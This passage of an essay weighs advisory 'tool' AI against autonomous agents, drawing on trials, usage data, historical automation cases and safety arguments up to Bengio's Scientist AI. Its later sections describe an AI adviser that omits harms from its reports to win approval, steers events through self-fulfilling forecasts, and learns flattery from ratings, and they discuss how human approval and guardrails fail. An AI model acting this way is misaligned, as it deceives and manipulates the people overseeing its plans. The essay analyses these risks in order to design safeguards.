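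Many of the doctors hardly used the AI. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out good recommendations it made. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the answers GPT-5.4 gave them. The scoring may have been a bit unfair to the doctors, because it counted every appropriate step that a plan left out, and an experienced doctor might not bother to write down routine counselling or follow-up.

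### When advice has to produce results

A test only requires choosing the right answer, but in a laboratory or a business, someone also has to act on it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the effect of AI advice in an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. Neither group received a protocol or training on the equipment.

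The main test was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it.

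AI seems to have helped people more with starting tasks than with finishing them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. In another task, participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

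The group with AI and the group without it both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. As the trial went on, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

This trial doesn't provide a captured share because it didn't include an autonomous AI for comparison. A language model can't do physical lab work, so the comparison would require an AI running a robotic laboratory. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A better model might correct the DNA sequences, but its users would still have to learn to keep cells alive.

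Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave some of them, chosen at random, an adviser based on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

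The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they acted on. This fits the idea that people who are good at something are better at judging advice about it. It also goes against Ide and Talamàs's prediction that advisory AI would mainly help the least knowledgeable. Their model leaves out the harm bad advice can do.

The experiment used GPT-4, and later models may give advice that is harder to misuse. None of the businesses were run by AI, so we can't calculate a captured share from this experiment either. An AI manager would have had to choose among the same suggestions, and nobody knows whether it would have chosen like the successful entrepreneurs or the struggling ones.

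### An assistant or an agent?

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested what autonomy adds by having 20 students work with both an assistant and an agent. The students already regularly used the assistant, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files, run programs and react to the results. The students got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands.

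The experiment didn't test students without AI, so it only gives an upper limit on the captured share. That limit is 25/60, or 42%, which assumes the students would have solved nothing alone. If they would have solved 10% alone, the share falls to 15/50, or 30%. These figures are very rough because there were only 20 students.

But the agent would not have scored 60% by itself. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve, and the students read the agent's work, asked it to run tests and told it what to fix. The experiment compared two ways of working with AI, one of which gave the AI much more freedom, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the person were removed altogether.

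Much of the benefit seems to have come from OpenHands handling setup. Students using Copilot had to install the right version of the programming language and other software themselves before they could run any code, which took one of them about eight minutes. Among students who got a task right, those using Copilot spent 25 minutes on it. Those using OpenHands spent 12.5 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, or about 28 minutes including the time they waited for it. The agent reduced active work, which is valuable only if people can use the waiting time for something else.

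Few people who favour tool AI would object to an AI installing software on an isolated computer. Karnofsky proposed giving a tool permission for a short list of harmless actions, and such a tool might get much of the agent's advantage here. It might also be easier to supervise, since 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade developers to use AI on each task. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they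 could use it.

That result no longer applies to current tools. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 that eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

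METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part. METR also had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited. The experiment was therefore weakest at measuring the work agents do while their users do something else, which is what agents are supposed to do best. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up, but that this way of measuring the speedup had become unreliable.

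Neither METR experiment measured a captured share, because neither tested AI working without a developer. They also did not separate the effects of assistants from those of agents, since developers in the second experiment could use both.

The benchmark *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) compares agents alone with people who use them on office tasks that require information from many different files. Twenty experts who could use agents as assistants scored higher than agents working alone at every level of difficulty, so a company that wanted the best work would have kept its experts. The comparison left out experts without AI. If agents alone would have beaten those experts, the captured share is above 100%; otherwise, agents alone offered no gain to capture.

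Another experiment, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), varies autonomy more carefully. It gives an AI system instructions at five levels of autonomy, from waiting for the user's approval to acting much more independently, and measures the effect on costs and on how many orders a supply chain can fill. But the supply chain is simulated, so the experiment can't test how well real managers would use the advice.

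### What short tasks leave out

Most trials that do allow a captured share to be calculated use short tasks with clear answers. These tasks can make advice look more effective than it would be in practice, because they leave out the work of acting on it. A doctor in a trial is finished after picking the right answer, but in a clinic they would still have to arrange the tests, chase the results and change the plan if something unexpected turned up.

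They also tend to leave out time. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take a doctor 20 to 30 minutes. An AI running enough copies at once could answer thousands of questions in that time. Measured by correct answers per hour, the captured share would be close to zero instead of 71%, though that matters mainly where doctors have a backlog.

Short tasks can also make advice look worse than it is, because the AI gets all the relevant information in writing. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of written cases correctly alone and 85% with AI, while the AI gets 90% alone. The captured share is 10/15, or 67%. In a real clinic, one case in five might depend on something nobody wrote down, such as how the patient walks. If the AI gets only 30% of those cases right, its overall score falls to 78%. Suppose the doctors' scores stay the same, because they can see the patient. Advice still adds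 10 percentage points to the doctors' unaided score, but the AI alone would add only 3, so the captured share is 333%.

The doctors in these trials also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Chanda and colleagues never told their doctors whether its advice had been correct. A doctor who used the same system every day for a year and found out what happened to her patients might learn which of its answers to doubt. She might also get so used to it being right that she stopped checking.

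## Where people can choose, do they keep AI as an adviser?

In ordinary use, unlike in experiments, people decide for themselves how to work with AI, and can change their minds if it goes badly. If advisory AI were a local optimum, people who gave an AI slightly more freedom would tend to do worse and then take the freedom back. Usage records give some evidence about whether this happens, but most come from companies that sell AI. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

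### Asking, doing and delegating

People who use ChatGPT ask for advice more often than they hand over work. OpenAI classed 49% of messages as "Asking" and said the category was growing. According to United Nations University, another 40% were "Doing", such as a request to draft a document, and 11% were "Expressing", where people share thoughts or feelings. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample covers consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025. Among messages about work, 56% were "Doing". *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same categories to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and also finds that work messages lean towards "Doing".

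But "doing" here is still mostly tool AI. For example, ChatGPT drafts an email and the user sends it. For most of the period, ChatGPT could do little except answer, so these figures show what people wanted from an adviser but not whether they would have preferred an agent.

Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document". In augmentation, the user learns something, gets feedback or works on a task with Claude over several rounds. Asking Claude for a translation and checking it before use therefore counts as automation, although the person is using Claude as tool AI.

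In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) put augmentation at 56% of conversations on its chat website in January 2025 and 52% that November. In August 2025 it had dropped to 47%, and automation briefly overtook it at 49%. By February 2026 augmentation was at 53%, according to PPC Land. From the chat website alone, it would seem that people tried delegating more and then changed their minds.

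People may have moved their delegated work elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from the chat website to its programming interface, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. Suppose people start 100 conversations on the website and delegate in 50 of them. If 20 of the delegated jobs move to Claude Code, the share of website conversations that involve delegation falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though people delegate as much as before.

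People also delegate more of the same kind of work when the product makes it easy. In Anthropic's data from spring 2026, the typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. On Anthropic's five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chats. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

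### What users do with an approval step

Coding agents provide better evidence, because their users can choose between approving each action and letting the agent run. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble.

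This is evidence against a local optimum in coding, since people who had tried more autonomy generally didn't go back. It isn't conclusive, because users who had a bad experience may have quit Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so even someone who had approved nothing would usually get control back within a minute. Only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown a lot, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 in January 2026.

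Anthropic also looked at individual actions that agents took through its programming interface, about half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the more complex tasks. Claude made all these classifications, and it couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later.

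The approvals that people do give may not mean much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users accepted 97% of permission requests. That could be sensible, because most commands are harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one request in each session for an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89%.

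The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The experiment probably understates how well people do, since the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

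Users took plans much more seriously than individual commands, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command that comes after many others, and a bad plan wastes more of the user's time. People seem willing to keep an approval step that gives them a say in the direction of the work, even as they stop approving each command.

The small step to automatic approval seems worthwhile, though partly because human approval had already become so poor. Anthropic says team and enterprise customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have been keener or busier. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

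### Inside an AI company

Anthropic's staff delegate more work to AI than most of its customers do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so some now build tools to monitor the agents.

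Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Eliminating all of that waiting would make the sessions five times faster, but removing the need for approval would save less, because only some of the waiting is for approval. The person may be in a meeting or may not yet know what she wants Claude to do next, and an agent that didn't need her permission would still have to wait for her to decide.

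In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. This is a very fast move towards autonomy at a company that knows the technology well and has strong reasons to want it to work. But both Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their training in 2026 after safety incidents.

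### Why usage doesn't measure value

People delegate the tasks that suit an agent. Suppose an office gives an agent 90 of its 100 weekly tasks and saves $1 on each. The other ten are delicate, and the agent would lose $50 on each. The usage data would show 90% delegation and a good result every time, but delegating all 100 tasks would turn a $90 gain into a $410 loss.

A low share of delegated requests can also be misleading. An engineer who asks Claude fifty questions during the day and sets one agent running overnight has delegated less than 2% of her requests, but the agent may have done most of the work. Even frequent delegation doesn't mean that AI can do whole jobs without people. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, says that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database.

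The same problem affects comparisons of success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in data from November 2025, Claude's success rate through the programming interface fell below 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that the success rate on the chat website would not fall that low until tasks reached about 19 hours. Its researchers think the difference is because people in a chat can correct Claude as it works. If so, human involvement helps a great deal on long tasks. But people may also bring different tasks to the chat website, and Claude judged its own success.

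Chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier worked with Claude over more rounds and delegated less than newer users did. Their conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users let Claude do more without approving each action. People who know these systems well may hand over individual actions but keep control of the direction, which would also fit the high rejection rate for plans. The difference may also arise because chat and Claude Code have different users doing different work.

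A whole company's gain from AI may depend less on how much it delegates than on whether it changes how it works. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Advisory AI could therefore be a local optimum, because a company might gain very little by adding an agent to its existing procedures but a lot by rebuilding them. However, all the companies were Anthropic customers, and those that reorganised and regretted it might not have stayed customers.

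### Chess, trading and drones

Chess, trading and drone warfare, which Gwern uses as examples, have all moved towards autonomy, but for different reasons.

In "advanced chess", players may use chess programs during a game. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used programs to check for blunders. Later, players picked among moves suggested by several programs, which worked well for a while. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, has written that in a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters because the amateurs were better at managing their programs. But by around 2007, according to Gwern, people were losing games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

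People's mistakes drove this change more than their slowness did. In correspondence chess, players can consult programs and have days to think about a move, but they still add little to the programs' play, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Chess is unusually well suited to autonomous AI, however, because everything relevant is on the board. The player has no information that the program lacks, whereas a doctor might know something about a patient that a program doesn't.

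High-frequency trading firms let software trade without human approval because trades happen in millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital to show that people may struggle to work out what has gone wrong before the losses mount. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put much of the blame on missing automatic limits. It also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them. A person approving trades would have been far too slow to help, but a cap on the total value of orders could have stopped the losses early.

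AI can still serve as an adviser in slower kinds of investing. In February 2026, Anthropic saw rapid growth in automated workflows that monitor markets, propose specific investments and inform traders. Most of this work is advisory, unless the customer has connected the proposals to a program that places the trades.

Gwern's explanation for making drones autonomous stresses a shortage of pilots and competition with Russia and China. He wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where lost communications became a bigger reason. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres, so developers added software that keeps steering towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share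 of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Armies are unlikely to give up a gain that large voluntarily. But only the steering is autonomous, and the pilot still decides what to attack.

Gwern also describes the Pentagon as gradually retreating from a promise always to keep a person in the decision-making loop. Human control has eroded in places, but the Pentagon started from a weaker rule than he implies. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and did not require a person to approve every shot. Warships had carried guns that could fire at incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s, because a crew might have only seconds to respond.

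### Doctors, pilots and drivers

People have kept more of the decisions in medicine. That could be because the law requires it, because somebody has to be liable for mistakes, or because AI isn't good enough. If the law is the obstacle, autonomy should spread soon after the law changes, but if AI isn't good enough, changing the law won't have that effect.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that language models could in theory speed up authorising prescription refills, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. In January 2026, Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its rules for the trial, and doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The company obtained malpractice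 insurance for the AI. Autonomy arrived as soon as the legal and liability problems were resolved, which suggests that ability wasn't the main obstacle. But a renewal is one of the easiest decisions in medicine, because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

American law gives companies a reason to build medical software that advises doctors, even if it could work alone. Software that helps doctors decide can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. An early exception to this advisory role was a system authorised in 2018, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its makers accepted liability for its performance.

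Poor performance is also a reason to keep AI as an adviser. A widely used sepsis warning system missed two-thirds of cases when University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021. Letting that system start treatment by itself would have been a bad idea whatever the law allowed. The trials in which AI outscored doctors used much better systems, but mostly tested them on written cases.

Airline pilots are a less straightforward example because they supervise an agent, the autopilot, which already flies most of a typical flight. Gwern argues that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. But accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose that for every 10 accidents, pilots cause 8 and prevent another 20. Removing the pilots would raise the number of accidents from 10 to 22.

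Nobody knows how many accidents are prevented, which makes regulators cautious. In 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that having one pilot at the controls during cruise couldn't yet be shown to be as safe as having two. The law and the doubts about performance are hard to separate in this case, because the law stays in place until somebody resolves the doubts.

One aviation system was at first only an adviser. When two planes are about to collide, a device in each cockpit tells its pilots to climb or descend. In 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, a controller told one crew to descend while the device told them to climb. They followed the controller, the other crew descended as their own device instructed, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the device even if a controller disagrees. On some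 newer Airbus planes, the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre itself. Once pilots were expected to do whatever the device told them, there was little reason for them to do it by hand.

Cars come closest to showing a local optimum, where a small change makes things worse but a much larger one could make them better. Driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, falls between the satnav and the robotaxi. Around 2013, Google let employees try a driver-assistance system on motorways and filmed them. Some used their phones or put on make-up, and at least one fell asleep. Google decided that handing control back to an inattentive driver was too dangerous, and worked on cars that need no driver, which it hoped would improve on ordinary driving.

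The larger step, to driverless cars, took years, a lot of money and permission from the authorities. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, which General Motors owned, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Driverless cars also shift liability, because a driver using driver assistance is usually responsible for watching the road, while a robotaxi company has no driver to blame. This gives carmakers a reason to stay with assistance even after full autonomy becomes technically possible.

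Tesla has tried to reach driverless operation gradually. It sold supervised driver assistance for years, then started a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. A company can take this route if it can keep selling the intermediate product, but the route relies on millions of drivers to keep watching a system that rarely needs correction.

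## Can a very capable adviser remain only an adviser?

Pilots have no time to check an order from their collision-avoidance device. With a very capable adviser, people could have plenty of time and still be unable to check its plans, because the plans would be too complicated. They would still approve the plans, but the adviser would in effect make the decision.

### The search behind the advice

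Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that the example of Google Maps makes tool AI look simpler than it is. A route planner works on a world that people have already reduced to roads and distances. A general planner would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans and explain them, and nobody knew how to build any of these abilities.

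Finding good plans is hard because no computer can try them all. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone can check whether a series of turns solves a Rubik's Cube, but computer scientists needed about 30 years to develop a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A system that found better plans than people can would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs. It would then have most of what makes an agent powerful, except that it wouldn't carry out the plan.

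The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A powerful search may satisfy the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit instead worked as a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

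Bostrom also worried that a program could do harm while it was still searching for an answer, before it gave any advice. A sophisticated program has to plan where to look, what data to collect and how to use its computing power, and the best plan might start with taking over more computers. Operators can reduce this danger by running the search on an isolated machine with a fixed amount of computing power, but isolation also limits the data the program can collect.

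Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first. He saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because a tool has no goal that trickery would serve. He also pointed out that ordinary software already gives people usable explanations of calculations they could never follow. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and explaining any of its predictions would have been very hard. Today's language models are much closer to the Netflix entry than to Google Maps in how hard their outputs are to explain.

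The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique. In a comment that Karnofsky published with it, Muehlhauser listed the tool argument among the points the institute had not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky later moved closer to his critics on a related point. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), he argued that developers who train powerful AI by trial and error could produce systems with aims nobody intended. Removing the step that executes the plan would not remove those aims.

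### Checking a plan nobody could have found

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists could not confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold and behave as predicted.

But they could make the protein and test it, first in cells and then in animals and patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. People can safely use a plan they don't understand if they can try it on a small scale, notice any harm in time and stop. This doesn't work for a reform of the whole banking system, or for a plan that only becomes dangerous once everyone has adopted it.

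When people can't run a trial, they have to rely on the adviser's summary. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) calls the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". An AI asked to prevent human suffering might propose funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and running one program. People would know only from the summary whether this plan led to curing all diseases or killing everyone.

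Since no summary can list every consequence of a large plan, designers need a rule for choosing which to include. If the rule covers health and income but not people's freedom to run their own lives, the best-scoring plan may sacrifice that freedom with no sign of it in the summary. Designers can't solve this by asking for several summaries and picking the best, because they can't judge a summary without knowing the plan. They could train the system on small problems whose consequences they know, and spot-check its work on large ones. Armstrong thought this protection was weak but better than nothing.

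Much depends on whether the software ranks plans or ranks reports. Suppose a farmer wants a bigger harvest. Plan A would raise it by 30% but pollute the well, while plan B would raise it by 20% and do no damage.

| Report | Gain if followed | Chance the farmer accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, mentioning the well | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Plan A, omitting the well | 30% | 90% | 27% |
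| Plan B | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Software that ranks plans by what they would achieve if followed will put plan A first whether or not the report mentions the well. Software that ranks reports by what happens after the farmer reads them will choose the one that omits the well. A reader who replied to Armstrong used this distinction to defend Karnofsky, whose tool ranks plans and then describes them. The defence is good for a program that someone wrote line by line, but it holds for a trained system only if the training didn't reward reports for their effects.

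Armstrong thought planning around people's reactions would distort the advice in two more ways. People will abandon a plan they come to dislike, so the planner would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It would also favour plans that bring people back for more advice, because most plans would work better with a superintelligent AI overseeing them. He concluded a tool was only slightly safer than an agent, and preferred an oracle, which has a goal but may only answer questions.

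An oracle can be made safer by keeping it ignorant. Another reader suggested an oracle that receives only some axioms and a statement to prove, and is reset after each problem. It would know nothing about people, so it would not know how to manipulate them. But as someone else replied, it could only do abstract mathematics. It would need to know physics to help engineers, and a lot about people to help with medicine or government, so the most useful advisers would be the hardest to make safe in this way.

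### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an adviser without goals affects the world when people act on its advice. Suppose an AI publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true chance is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI publishes. In other cases, no forecast is accurate. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it, and if it predicts a jam, they stay away.

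*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The bank forecast would then be 5%. This stops the AI from steering events through its forecasts, but it gives bad answers when publishing a forecast greatly changes the outcome. The app would predict a clear road, because the road would be clear if nobody saw the prediction, and would send everyone there.

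*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were released. Separate software then chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate, using a rule that auditors can read. The rule might be to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm, in this case 5%. That rule is sensible, but whoever writes it is deciding what should happen to the bank.

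Bengio and colleagues also show how a system could use accurate forecasts to steer events. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast but always stays between 25% and 75%. Suppose the system forecasts 75% whenever the counter is to the left of some target and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast is accurate, yet the forecasts push the counter towards the target. To prevent this, they require the system to treat equally likely futures symmetrically. In this example, the requirement rules out steering towards any target except the one in the middle.

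### Training for approval

Companies train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the training rewards answers for their effect on the reader. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. An adviser trained this way can learn to influence people without anyone giving it that goal, much as YouTube's recommendation system did.

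*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes human approval a weaker safeguard, because approval only protects people who can still reject a plan after hearing the case for it. The study doesn't show that assistants manipulate people who come to them for advice. But if training or a dishonest operator directed the same skill at winning approval, people might reject very few bad plans.

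### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a capable adviser that doesn't try to influence anyone is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, some of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The system would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers find safer ways to build more intelligent AI. The 2026 paper concentrates on the component that estimates the probabilities, called the Predictor.

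An ordinary language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. Bengio and colleagues worry that it also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. Their first step is therefore to label the training data by source. For example, a claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts.

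The Predictor then has to explain why people made each claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. An independent laboratory would report success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 10% if it didn't, so its favourable report would raise the chance to 90%. The manufacturer would report success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 80% if it didn't, so its favourable report would raise the chance only to 53%. Training pushes the Predictor's answers towards this kind of updated probability, called a Bayesian posterior, given all the records. A user can then ask how likely the drug is to work, rather than what a doctor would probably write about it.

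For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and uses these estimates to reach its answer. People can read the statements, although the Predictor might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and developers may not choose between versions according to what happened when people used them. They can add those outcomes to the records for a later round of training, but only as more facts for the Predictor to explain. The rule forbids using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. It also forbids keeping whichever of two versions retained more customers, which a company might do without thinking of it as training.

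The last part is a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the odds would roughly triple, and a guardrail that allows them only to double would withhold the answer. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but a doctor who needs one in an emergency may be worse off without it. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

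### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a bad Predictor could let its own harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a Predictor whose answers, despite the guardrail, raise the risk of the specified harm too far.

They sort all possible Predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. Then

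chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

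The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. If all 10,000 mistakes came from one misconception, such as treating emotional dependence as harmless, the fraction could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that such misconceptions would be rare because they would conflict with other things the Predictor has to explain. That seems likely for a wild misconception, but less likely for a subtle one that leaves nearly every other answer unchanged.

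The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by coincidence. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the estimate right.

The ideal Predictor must also be safe, which the theorem doesn't establish. Its answers are honest, but they could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Many small risks could also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, even though every answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that someone must check or assume that the answers are safe taken together.

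Their result also doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, harm from ordinary mistakes, data deliberately chosen to cause harm, or several Predictors that affect one another. The 2026 paper describes what the labelling software must do but doesn't supply it, and reports no tests of a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that labelling adds information without removing any, so the Predictor could in principle match a language model trained on the same data. Until someone builds one, nobody can estimate what share of an agent's gain it would capture.

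### From adviser to agent

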